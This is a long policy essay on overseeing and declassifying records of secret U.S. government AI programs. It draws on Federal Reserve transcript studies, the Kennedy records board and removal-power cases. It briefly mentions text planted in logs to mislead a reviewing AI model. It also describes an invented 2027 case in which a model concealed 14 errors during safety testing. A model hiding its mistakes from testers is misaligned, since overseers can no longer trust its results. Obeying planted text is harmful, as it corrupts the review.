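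The reviewing model might also come from the company whose safety failures are in the file. Even if the company did nothing improper, the model could share a blind spot with the one under investigation. A log might also contain text that misleads the reviewing model, either planted by an attacker or produced accidentally by another AI model. And a fault in the software affects every record it handles, whereas a careless human reviewer mishandles only some of the boxes.

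Current models are not reliable enough to work unchecked. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two that led Epoch's capability index, did tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

Sampling can measure how often the software is wrong. After the software has sorted the records, staff draw some at random and review each one without seeing the software's decision. If they check 3,000 records marked for release and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. A release of a million records could still contain nearly 1,000 mistakes. Random sampling is therefore enough for routine correspondence, but a person should read every page of records that cover biological tests, unpatched weaknesses or anything that might identify a source before they are released.

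The board's own staff should check the samples, because an agency has little reason to look for records it has wrongly kept closed. They should examine the withheld records as carefully as the released ones. Any reader can point out a mistake once a record is public, but if the software wrongly withholds a dissenting memo, the board's staff may be the only people who could find it.

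## Would the prospect of later disclosure change what officials do, and would it come too late?

In the invented 2027 case, a test engineer wrote a dissent and a deputy director signed a memo overruling it. If both had expected the public to read those papers two years later, the deputy director might have looked harder at the 14 concealed mistakes, or approved the model by telephone and written nothing. The engineer might have rechecked the results before objecting, or kept quiet.

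Supporters of disclosure expect officials to take more care, because those who will have to defend their reasons in public have a motive to find good ones. Opponents argue that people reason best when they can say something foolish and take it back, and that officials who fear future readers will write less and hide their doubts.

Older secret programs offer mixed evidence on whether officials write less frankly when they expect disclosure. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in a memo that it was hiding human experiments to avoid lawsuits. It probably would not have written this down if it had expected historians to read it. But secrecy doesn't guarantee a frank record. The officials whom the Church Committee questioned had spoken indirectly about the assassination plots at a time when they had little reason to expect publication.

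### An accident at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed out nearly every word and filed a copy.

Most members learned this in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. From November, members assumed their future remarks would be published on the same terms, and the Fed made that official in February 1995. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew the public would read it. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland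 pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested his prediction by recording whether each member spoke for or against Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts. Their formal votes, which the public could always see, did not change. This is weak evidence that members had not simply come to agree with Greenspan, because dissenting votes were so rare. Meade and Stasavage suggest that publicity may have let his views dominate policy. They also point out that James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the Constitutional Convention of 1787.

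Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They used software to sort the language of the transcripts into 40 topics, and counted statements, questions and numbers. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal, largely without a script.

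Differences between the years before and after 1993 could reflect changes in the economy rather than publicity. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, because someone with little reputation has more to gain or lose from how future readers judge them. The lower half of the table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993.

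| Change after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| All members: numbers cited | +53% | +45% |
| All members: statements made | No clear change | −16% |
| All members: questions asked | No clear change | −29% |
| Newcomers, relative to veterans: numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Newcomers, relative to veterans: statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Newcomers, relative to veterans: questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

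Newcomers came better prepared to discuss the economy and raised a wider range of topics when they did. Once Greenspan stated his position, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and were slightly less likely to disagree. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these patterns, so newcomers were probably not already drifting that way.

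Hansen and colleagues tested which effect was stronger by measuring whether the topics a member raised turned up later in other people's remarks. After 1993, newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But a topic can also spread because it is safe to discuss in public, and the measure cannot show whether the committee set better interest rates.

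Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to answer that question with a statistical model of 5,570 recommendations that members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They estimated how often each member favored the policy that suited the economy. They too found less disagreement after 1993, especially among the governors, whose rate fell by about ten percentage points from 29%. Yet publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, because members held back their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms. The overall result depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad, and on the model's assumptions about what members knew.

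The Fed may not keep its policy of releasing meeting transcripts. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) reported in May that Kevin Warsh, then about to become chairman, thought the transcripts had undermined debate. In a 2023 interview, he had proposed taping only a final round when members reach their decision. That would preserve the conclusions but lose most of the arguments. The equivalent in the AI case would be keeping the deputy director's memo without the engineer's dissent.

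### How far secret officials resemble central bankers

Members of the Fed's committee had no control over whether their meetings were recorded, but an official in a secret AI program usually decides what to write down. The same nervousness that makes central bankers speak more guardedly could therefore lead the official to write nothing. The Fed studies cannot measure this risk, because transcripts existed in both of the periods they compare.

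Even at the Fed, some discussion took place outside the recorded meetings. One former governor recalled that Greenspan visited the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits don't explain the findings of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when the researchers excluded the governors. But an AI program has no fixed meeting at which members must state their views, so its officials could move a difficult conversation off the record much more easily.

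Central bankers are also public figures, and their next job may depend on what banks, universities or politicians think of them. Few outsiders will judge an intelligence analyst by name, so the analyst has less to gain from a good public reputation. The analyst may have more to fear, though, since a bad decision about a secret system could lead to a lawsuit or an investigation. A senior official who hopes to work for an AI company later may care more about pleasing that company than about impressing historians.

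The results for newcomers are the most relevant to AI, because the people who run safety tests are often junior. If they behaved like the Fed's newcomers, they would test more thoroughly but object less when a superior announced a decision. Hiding their names for some years might make them less reluctant to object. The Fed already publishes minutes after a few weeks without identifying the speakers, and full transcripts after five years, according to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency*. But colleagues on a small team would still know who "Test Engineer 1" was. The engineer's boss would also read the dissent at once, so delaying its public release would not help an engineer who feared the boss's reaction.

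### How delay weakens the deterrent

Suppose an official would rate the harm of being exposed tomorrow, with certainty, at 100. The official gives exposure 5% less weight for each year of delay, and stops caring about it after leaving office. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the table assumes that a board releases every surviving record.

| Delay | Cost after allowing for delay | Chance that the record survives | Chance that the official is still in office | Deterrent left |
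|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90 | 95% | 80% | 69 |
| 5 years | 77 | 90% | 60% | 42 |
| 10 years | 60 | 70% | 40% | 17 |
| 25 years | 28 | 50% | 5% | Less than 1 |

The last column is the product of the other three. At 25 years, the official's departure lowers the figure most. Preserving every record would raise the ten-year figure from 17 to 24, but the 25-year figure would still be only about 1. Former officials do care about their reputations, and if they cared a fifth as much as serving officials, the 25-year figure would rise to about 3. If an agency lawfully destroyed its test records five years after replacing a model, the prospect of their disclosure would not deter anyone after that.

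A longer delay also makes officials less afraid to write candidly, so no delay can keep all of the discipline and remove all of the fear. The two may weaken at different rates, however. A faint chance of embarrassment in 2052 won't persuade many people to rerun a safety test that might take weeks, but it might be enough to make them leave an awkward sentence out of a memo, which takes no effort. A 25-year rule could therefore discourage frank writing a little while doing almost nothing to encourage care. Shorter delays look better on this reasoning, though the only good test so far is the Fed's five-year delay.

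### Is 25 years too late?

If the deputy director was wrong to approve the model in 2027, a reader who learns this in 2052 cannot correct the mistake. The agency will have replaced the model many times by then, and the fault that made the original model hide its errors may have disappeared or done its harm decades earlier. If a badly tested AI system caused an irreversible catastrophe, even complete records would be of little use.

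A delayed accounting comes too late to correct the original mistake, but it has other uses, such as identifying people who may still be owed compensation. If an AI model wrongly linked someone to a terrorist group, that person might have lost a job or a visa without ever learning why. The government paid the families of plutonium patients about 50 years after the injections, which was shamefully late but still worth something to them.

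Agencies also change their practices more slowly than their software. A file showing how a deputy director overruled a failed test may describe an approval process that the agency still uses, and Congress could change that process even if the model is no longer in use. The radiation committee's work led to stricter rules on secret human research, although the experiments it studied had ended two decades earlier. Historians would also learn what happened, and voters could judge an agency's new assurances by whether its earlier ones proved reliable.

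The objection is much weaker against shorter delays. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, and to consider releasing them. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues that these opinions, though partly blacked out, have taught the public how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She thinks the government could similarly disclose more about its secret AI than people assume. A court opinion sets out its reasons in order, so it is easier to publish than scattered emails and test results. An agency could make its AI decisions easier to release by writing them up in the same way.

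A short delay is worth choosing at the start, because delays tend to persist. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* notes that the Fed kept its five-year lag for transcripts even as it began to disclose much more immediately after meetings. Even a two-year delay may span several generations of an AI model, so someone has to watch officials while they are still making the decisions.

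### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* why secret government AI is hard to scrutinize. National security decisions are a black box to most outsiders because officials classify so much and courts usually defer to the president. Many AI systems are also black boxes, since even their programmers often cannot explain a particular answer. When an agency uses such a system in secret, officials may not fully understand the decisions they are hiding from outsiders.

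The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how this could weaken the usual checks. A government lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, and therefore whether the government was entitled to that data. Engineers gain power over lawyers and policymakers because their choices about what a system prioritizes can settle questions of law or policy. When the system makes a mistake, its developer, the contractor and the officer who relied on it can all blame one another. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". She notes that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents its self-driving cars cause. Before using a model, an agency could likewise name one official to answer for the model's errors.

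Her argument also implies a limit on what declassification can do. If nobody understood why a model flagged a particular message in 2027, a board cannot reveal the reason by releasing the file. But the file can still show that testers reported concealed mistakes and that a named official accepted the risk, and most of what a delayed accounting needs to establish is human decisions of this kind. Later researchers might even understand an old model better than its users did, if someone kept a copy.

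### Who could watch while it happens?

The congressional intelligence committees can ask about a program while it is running, and Congress can cut off its money. Deeks says they often lack the staff and expertise to do this well. They may not know what to ask about. As Patel summarizes the book, legislators might never learn that analysts had used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or that an automated system had contributed to civilian deaths. Both parties also want to beat China in AI, which makes members less eager to slow a program.

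Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the one that requires presidents to report covert action. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. Patel points out that the covert action model is designed for separate operations that a president can report one at a time, whereas an AI system that helps battlefield commanders may run day and night. Congress would have to specify what triggers a report. It could reasonably start with a new deployment, a failed safety test or the withdrawal of a model, since each of these happens on a particular date.

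Inspectors general work inside agencies, where they audit programs and investigate misconduct. They can examine a model's logs before anyone deletes them, which neither Congress nor a later board can count on doing. But each is responsible for one agency, while a secret AI system may involve several. If the Commerce Department tests a model, a company modifies it and an intelligence agency deploys it, no single inspector general can easily investigate all three steps.

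In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (Just Security, April 2024), Patel and Patrick Toomey, another civil liberties lawyer, proposed a standing board to fill this gap. Their model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified files. They suggest either expanding that board or creating a new one, with authority over all AI in national security systems. The board would review each system from the first decision to deploy it and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Agencies would have to tell the board about every existing or planned system and let it examine training data, tests and models. The board could also seek subpoenas for companies' records through the attorney general.

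The existing privacy board could not do this work without much more money. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security alone. Its chair was the only full-time member, and it had often lacked enough members to act. Since its creation, it had produced eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. In 2025, after the president had removed several members, Beth Williams explained that the staff could still publish work as long as one member remained.

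Under the proposal, the new board could only recommend changes, so a determined agency could ignore it. But the proposal usefully requires the new board, unlike the privacy board, to seek declassification of its own reports and challenge secrecy it thinks excessive. Critics, including one of the privacy board's members, had faulted that board for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance program.

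A live board would also need to know which systems exist. President Biden's memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel suggested publishing summaries of the lists. The memorandum has since been rescinded, so overseers can no longer count on having the lists.

### Do live and delayed oversight help each other?

Overseers who monitor a program while it is running produce some of the best evidence for a later accounting. When an inspector general asks why an agency ignored a failed test, the agency has to answer, and both the question and the answer go on file. A declassification board ten years later could start with that file instead of searching millions of AI logs. An overseer can also tell an agency to keep records it would otherwise destroy.

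The prospect of publication can strengthen oversight of programs while they are still running. Patel argues that if agencies had to prepare detailed public disclosures, their internal overseers would almost certainly have to help write them, and so would learn more about the programs. Overseers would also know that the public might later judge their own work. A senator who was warned about a dangerous model and did nothing could not rely on the agency's secrecy to hide that inaction.

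Live oversight and later disclosure could also interfere with each other. Officials might tell an inspector general less if they expected the interview notes to be released in two years, much as newcomers at the Fed asked fewer questions when they expected their words to be published. Congress might also fund one and use it as a reason to neglect the other. A president who disliked a live board could promise that everything would be released eventually, and an agency could answer demands for its files by saying that cleared overseers had already read them.

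If Congress had to choose between live oversight and a declassification board, it should choose live oversight, because a board that opens files years later cannot stop a dangerous deployment. But the public has to take live oversight largely on trust. When an intelligence committee says it has examined a secret AI program and found it safe, voters cannot tell whether its members asked hard questions or just sat through a briefing. They can find out only when someone opens the committee's files as well as the agency's.

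## What would an AI records law have to say, and could a president defeat it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed a declassification board for AI records in a bill or in published research. Patel and Toomey came closest on Just Security, but the oversight board they proposed could not order the release of records.

Senators have proposed general reforms to government secrecy, but these would mostly rely on the officials who already run the system. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023*, a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner with cosponsors from both parties, would have put the director of national intelligence in charge of classification and declassification programs across the government. The Dissenter criticized the bill in *Classification Reform Bill Would Give President, Security Agencies Even More Power*. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks to Reform Federal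 Document Classification System* (Edwards, 2024) reports that Gary Peters's 2024 bill would have set up a presidential task force to reduce the backlog.

Anyone drafting an AI records law would therefore probably start from the Kennedy law, as the UFO bill's sponsors did, and change the parts that failed.

### Which records, and from what date

The law first has to define an AI program record. A definition limited to classified records would miss much of what the government hides, including its unpublished framework for testing companies' models. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nothing requires the group behind that framework to disclose how it assesses a model. But a definition that covered everything connected with AI would include the office chats of more than a million Pentagon staff. A better definition would start from decisions. It could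 cover any record, classified or not, that officials used or received when they chose to train, test, buy, deploy, restrict or withdraw an AI system, or asked a company to do so. Including records that officials received but did not use would cover warnings that nobody acted on.

The definition also has to cover decisions made well before the final signature. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in frontier AI, points out that releasing a model may be the last of hundreds of decisions. Earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, can make the release inevitable. Agencies will argue about how far back the definition goes, so the board should settle doubtful cases. The Kennedy board needed that power to stop the FBI from setting pages aside as irrelevant.

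A future secrecy law could override an AI records law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, even when it is done outside government. If Congress followed that precedent, AI research could become secret by statute, as nuclear bomb designs are. An AI records law should state that its release dates apply to decision records even if the research itself is secret.

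The duty to preserve records should begin the day the law takes effect, even if no board exists yet. The Kennedy law also banned destruction immediately, but it set no penalty, and the Secret Service destroyed two boxes of files. Congress could make destruction a specific crime, though the Justice Department would then have to prosecute officials of another agency. Instead or in addition, Congress could require an agency that destroyed a record to publish what the record had contained and who approved the destruction. This threat is milder, but it doesn't depend on a prosecutor.

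A requirement to preserve records is little use if officials write nothing down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how inspectors could check limits on AI development, suggests that high-risk organizations keep auditable records such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads. For government decisions, a one-page form might achieve more than a general order to keep good notes. It would name the person who decided, list the warnings that person had received, and record their response to each. An official could still fill it in dishonestly, but would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked about the warnings.

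Congress could start the board immediately, on a fixed later date, or after an event such as a serious accident. Waiting for an event would save money, but somebody has to declare that the event has happened. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concedes that under its own plan for notifying legislatures about certain AI operations, a government can escape the duty by never making the finding that triggers it. A fixed date is safer. The board's term should start once enough members have taken office to hold a vote, because the Kennedy and cold case boards both lost much of their terms before they had any members.

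### When the files would open

A single release date, like the Kennedy law's 25 years, is simple but comes too late for most AI decisions. Setting a date for each record would be more precise, but agencies could dispute each one. Congress could instead set dates by type of record. A summary of each decision could open after two years, the rest of the decision file after ten, and everything except a short list of dangerous material after 25.

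With a two-year delay, the president responsible for a summary may still be in office when it is due to open, and could try to block it. A summary written in March 2027 would open in March 2029, after President Trump had left office, but one written in March 2029 would open in March 2031, when the president responsible would probably still be in power. A five-year delay would always outlast the term in which officials made the decision, but it would remove much of the pressure on them to be careful. Two years still seems better for a summary, provided that a president who blocks it has to do so openly.

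The Assassination Records Review Board urged later declassification efforts to require agencies to prove by clear and convincing evidence that releasing a record would cause harm. It admitted that agencies had complained about the cost of meeting that standard. Congress could instead require agencies to show only that harm is more likely than not, which would cost less but keep more records secret.

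The law should set different standards for different parts of an AI file. Agencies should have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a decision record must stay closed. Model weights, answers from pathogen tests and unrepaired software weaknesses should stay closed until qualified reviewers find them safe to release. Such a rule might have prevented the release of nuclear secrets in the 1990s, when agencies opened old files in bulk. The law should also protect Social Security numbers and similar identifiers permanently, because the Kennedy law did not include privacy among its grounds for keeping records secret after 25 years.

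The law should require a public record of each postponement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a log for researchers who withhold dangerous findings, listing the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering, and the names of the people who signed. A board could publish the same details, with a sentence on the harm it expects from release. Readers would then know roughly how much was missing. Users of the Kennedy catalogue still don't know this, because the catalogue is incomplete.

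### Who would sit on the board

Historians and lawyers could judge whether an official's excuse was reasonable, but few of them could tell whether a page of test results would help someone make a pathogen. Congress could put technical experts on the board or only on its staff. If the experts were only on the staff, board members might simply defer to them when voting. Seats on the board would give the experts votes of their own, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

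A board of seven might have two historians or archivists, two lawyers, two people who have tested AI, and one specialist in biological or computer security. Members should sell any shares in AI companies, stay out of cases involving a former employer, and wait two years after leaving the board before working for an AI developer. These rules would shrink the pool of candidates, but they would help prevent conflicts of interest like the one the CIA created when it let George Joannides handle congressional investigators' requests about an operation he had helped to run.

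An AI board could avoid the Kennedy board's clearance delays by borrowing cleared employees from agencies that have no files at stake. Some of them might worry about offending future employers elsewhere in government, so the board should control their performance reviews while they work for it.

A president could stop the board from working by refusing to give its staff security clearances. Congress could set a deadline for each clearance decision, such as 60 days, and require written reasons for any refusal, but it might not be able to force an approval.

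### Making agencies search

Congress could let the board issue its own subpoenas, as the Kennedy board could, or require it to ask the attorney general to issue them. A board with its own subpoena power could act faster and would not depend on the Justice Department, which normally defends the agencies. But if a company ignored a subpoena, someone would have to sue to enforce it. The Supreme Court regards suing on the government's behalf as a core executive power, so a board with its own litigators would have a weaker claim to independence from the president.

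Agencies should sign compliance declarations earlier than they did for the Kennedy board. An AI board could require the first declaration within six months, listing every covered system and version, and an update each year. The declaration should also list the previous jobs of everyone who handles the board's requests. Anyone who made a false statement would face prosecution for perjury, which again depends on the Justice Department.

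An AI records law could require agencies to deposit a sealed copy of each decision file at the National Archives soon after the decision, a safeguard the Kennedy law lacked. Unlike the cold case board, a board that won a dispute would then not need the losing agency to hand anything over. The deposit would create a new target for spies, so it should leave out model weights, working cyberattacks and the names of sources.

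### Appeals, money and a closing date

Congress could make the board's decisions final, let agencies appeal to a court, or follow the Kennedy law and let them appeal to the president. Judges are independent but tend to defer on national security, while a final decision by the board would invite a constitutional challenge. An appeal to the president is most likely to survive in court, though it needs tighter limits than it had in 1992. If an agency neither appeals within 30 days nor complies, the Archives should publish its sealed copy. If the president does not answer an appeal within another 30 days, the record should become public. Neither the Kennedy law nor the cold case law had either default.

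To prevent bulk postponements like those of the Kennedy records, each postponement by the president should cover only one record, give a public reason, and expire after two years unless the president renews it.

The cold case board shows the danger of too little money and a hiring freeze. Annual appropriations would let Congress check an AI board's progress but would also let opponents underfund it, so multiyear funding would be safer. At the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2023 cost per employee, an AI board with 40 staff would need about $20 million a year, not counting secure offices or computers to sort the records. Congress should also exempt the board from general hiring freezes.

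An early closing date would keep the board from becoming a permanent bureaucracy, but it would encourage agencies to stall, as the Kennedy board found. For an AI board, new decisions would also keep creating records that come due 25 years later. Congress could give the board a renewable ten-year term and name the office that would take over its duties, including the duty to oppose requests for more secrecy.

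### Companies' trade secrets

Companies could object that their training methods and internal safety tests are trade secrets, and that publishing them would take private property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property for public use.

The leading case, Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), was about pesticides. A company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety research before it could sell a pesticide, and Congress had allowed the agency to publish some of that research. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that disclosing it can be a taking. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could require compensation.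 After 1978 the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data, so a company that submitted data anyway to sell its pesticide had no claim to compensation. Even a company with a good claim could generally sue only for money, not to prevent disclosure.

AI developers that have given the government early access to models since June 2026 may be in the same position as the companies that were promised confidentiality. Under the executive order, the testing framework should cover confidentiality and nondisclosure, although outsiders have not seen the terms. A law that retroactively opened those submissions could be expensive, while one that gave clear notice about future submissions would be legally safer. Delay would also help, because if a training method stays valuable for two to five years, a company would struggle to show much loss when a board published it after ten.

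The simplest approach is to make access to company records a condition of government contracts. A company that sells a model to an agency would agree to keep its safety tests for that version, show them to the board, and accept the release dates. Warner's bill has useful wording for this, since it counts records held by a contractor as government records if the contract gives the agency control of them. If a company declined a contract over these terms, the Pentagon might lose a model it wanted. Officials would therefore be tempted to grant exceptions, and the board should see all of them.

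Congress would take a bigger risk by imposing the same condition on every developer that wants to release a model publicly. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. A frontier model that can break into computers is arguably closer to a pesticide than to an ordinary product like raisins, but the Court has not considered that comparison.

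The law would also have to explicitly authorize the publication of trade secrets, because a criminal statute otherwise forbids federal employees to disclose them. If the conditions were too harsh, developers could leave the voluntary testing program. To keep them in it, the board could read a company's internal papers in confidence and publish only its findings about what officials had known. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* supports stronger oversight of more capable systems and says it is a priority to help overseers build the capacity for it. But a company that supports oversight in general may still be reluctant to publish its own failed tests.

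### Does the president own the secrets?

The main constitutional argument against the law comes from Department of the Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Court ruled that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It said that the president, as commander in chief, has authority to control access to national security information, and that this authority comes primarily from the Constitution and exists without any grant from Congress.

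Executive branch lawyers go further and argue that if the Constitution gives the president control of secrets, Congress cannot order a secret released against the president's wishes.

Egan does not go that far. The Court was interpreting a federal employment law, and it said that judges hesitate to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress sometimes can do so. Congress has also made rules about secrets for decades. The Atomic Energy Act created a category of secret information, and the Freedom of Information Act lets judges inspect classified records. A president may hold a power without any law and still have to follow a law that regulates its use.

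The argument is unsettled, however, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law forcing the release of a particular secret over a president's objection. Its recent reasoning about presidential power could hurt an AI records law. In June 2026 the Court treated the power to dismiss officials as no more subject to Congress's control than the power to grant pardons. A president's lawyers could argue that the same is true of control over military secrets.

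President George H. W. Bush raised this problem when he signed the Kennedy law. He objected that its grounds for secrecy left out internal deliberations and law enforcement information, and that it defined national security information too narrowly. He wrote that his authority to protect such information came from the Constitution and could not be limited by statute, though he expected to go beyond the law's grounds for secrecy only in extraordinary cases. The review board later recalled that the law's standards had "nearly sparked a constitutional battle". The law avoided one by giving the president the final decision on executive branch records.

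An AI law should keep that compromise, which lets the president keep a record secret but makes him or her take personal responsibility for doing so. Without it, a court might strike down the board's power to release anything, and a president would have a respectable reason to refuse.

### Can the president dismiss the board?

The Kennedy board considered its independence essential. That independence depended partly on a rule that the president could remove members only for cause, and such a rule would probably no longer work.

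In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. It ruled that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

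The ruling leaves some room for a records board. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature". It defined executive power partly as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties", while a declassification board would mostly give orders to agencies. But the powers that would make the board useful, overruling the CIA's director and subpoenaing companies, look much more executive than writing reports, so they would also make its members easier to dismiss.

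Congress could try to escape this dilemma by designing the board as a kind of court, since the justices left open whether judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from removal. That approach would probably fail. The Merit Systems Protection Board, where Egan appealed, also decides cases, yet Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported that a federal appeals court upheld Trump's removal of one of its members in December 2025. The day after Slaughter, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The refusal does not endorse the ruling, but it left the removal in place.

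Congress could also place the board in the legislative branch, outside the president's control. The board could then investigate and report, but it probably could not order the CIA to release a file, because Supreme Court decisions bar Congress from giving its own agents the power to execute the law.

### What happened to the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how quickly a president can stop an oversight body's work by dismissing its members. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a part-time Republican member. The board needs three members to conduct business. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could issue statements in her own name but not board reports. Several projects stalled, and the most advanced was an investigation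 of biometric screening at airports.

LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. That May, a district judge ruled that Congress had meant to protect the members from removal and that the protection was constitutional (Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025)). Less than six weeks later, on July 1, the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025)). The judges pointed out that the statute contained no language restricting removal, and that courts infer such a restriction only for bodies that decide cases. The board's job was to analyze the executive branch's actions and give advice.

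The court then delayed the appeal until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter. The appeal was still pending on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the members. Four days later, a panel considered the removal of members of two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The privacy board was probably one of them. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

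The case could show whether the Supreme Court's remark about investigative bodies gives them any protection. But the judges could avoid that question by ruling for the president because Congress never wrote a restriction into the law. An AI records law should therefore state the restriction explicitly, in case a court upholds it, and say that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes the restriction down.

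A member who eventually won in court might still win too late. By late 2026, LeBlanc and Felten had been out of office for nearly two years, almost half of the four-year term that Congress originally gave the cold case board.

### Safeguards that survive dismissal

Congress can prepare for a hostile president by having each record open on a set date unless the board votes to postpone it. If records instead stayed closed until the board voted to open them, a president could keep them secret by emptying the board. With release as the default, an empty board could not postpone anything, so agencies that wanted more time would have a reason to ask the president to fill the seats. The short list of dangerous material would stay closed either way, and the president could still intervene over a particular record.

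Voting rules could make it harder for a president to replace the members with loyalists. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, and that the Senate can reject nominees. A quorum rule alone would be dangerous, since the privacy board's quorum requirement stopped its work. But requiring five of seven members to agree before postponing a record's release would favor disclosure.

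| What a president might do | What could still work | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate nobody, or dismiss the members | Release dates that apply without a vote | Poor searches that nobody checks |
| Appoint loyalists | Senate confirmation and a five-vote rule for postponement | A cooperative Senate |
| Block records in bulk | Lawsuits demanding a reason for each record | Years of delay |
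| Deny the staff clearances or money | Reports to Congress, which sets the budget | A stalled review in the meantime |
| Claim White House papers as private property, as in the case now on appeal | Copies in agency files | The loss of discussions that stayed inside the White House |
| Tell agencies to ignore the law | Copies already held by Congress | Secrecy for anything not yet handed over |

Even after a release date passes, somebody at the Archives has to publish the record, and the president can dismiss the head of the Archives too. The law should therefore let anyone request a record after its date and sue if the Archives does not release it. It should require judges to read the record privately and apply the law's own test, not the weaker one in the Freedom of Information Act. Lawsuits would be slow, as the one over the Kennedy files has been, but they would make a president defend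 secrecy before a judge.

An AI records law would be easier to enforce if it specified which records to declassify and by what date. A 2022 law required the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information on the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service, and that wording left the director free to decide what was appropriate.

A requirement to report to Congress would survive because it does not limit whom the president may dismiss. An AI law could repeat the Kennedy law's requirement that the president explain any removal to Congress. It could also require agencies to report each decision to deploy or withdraw a model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* points out that the June 2026 order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability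 Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf.

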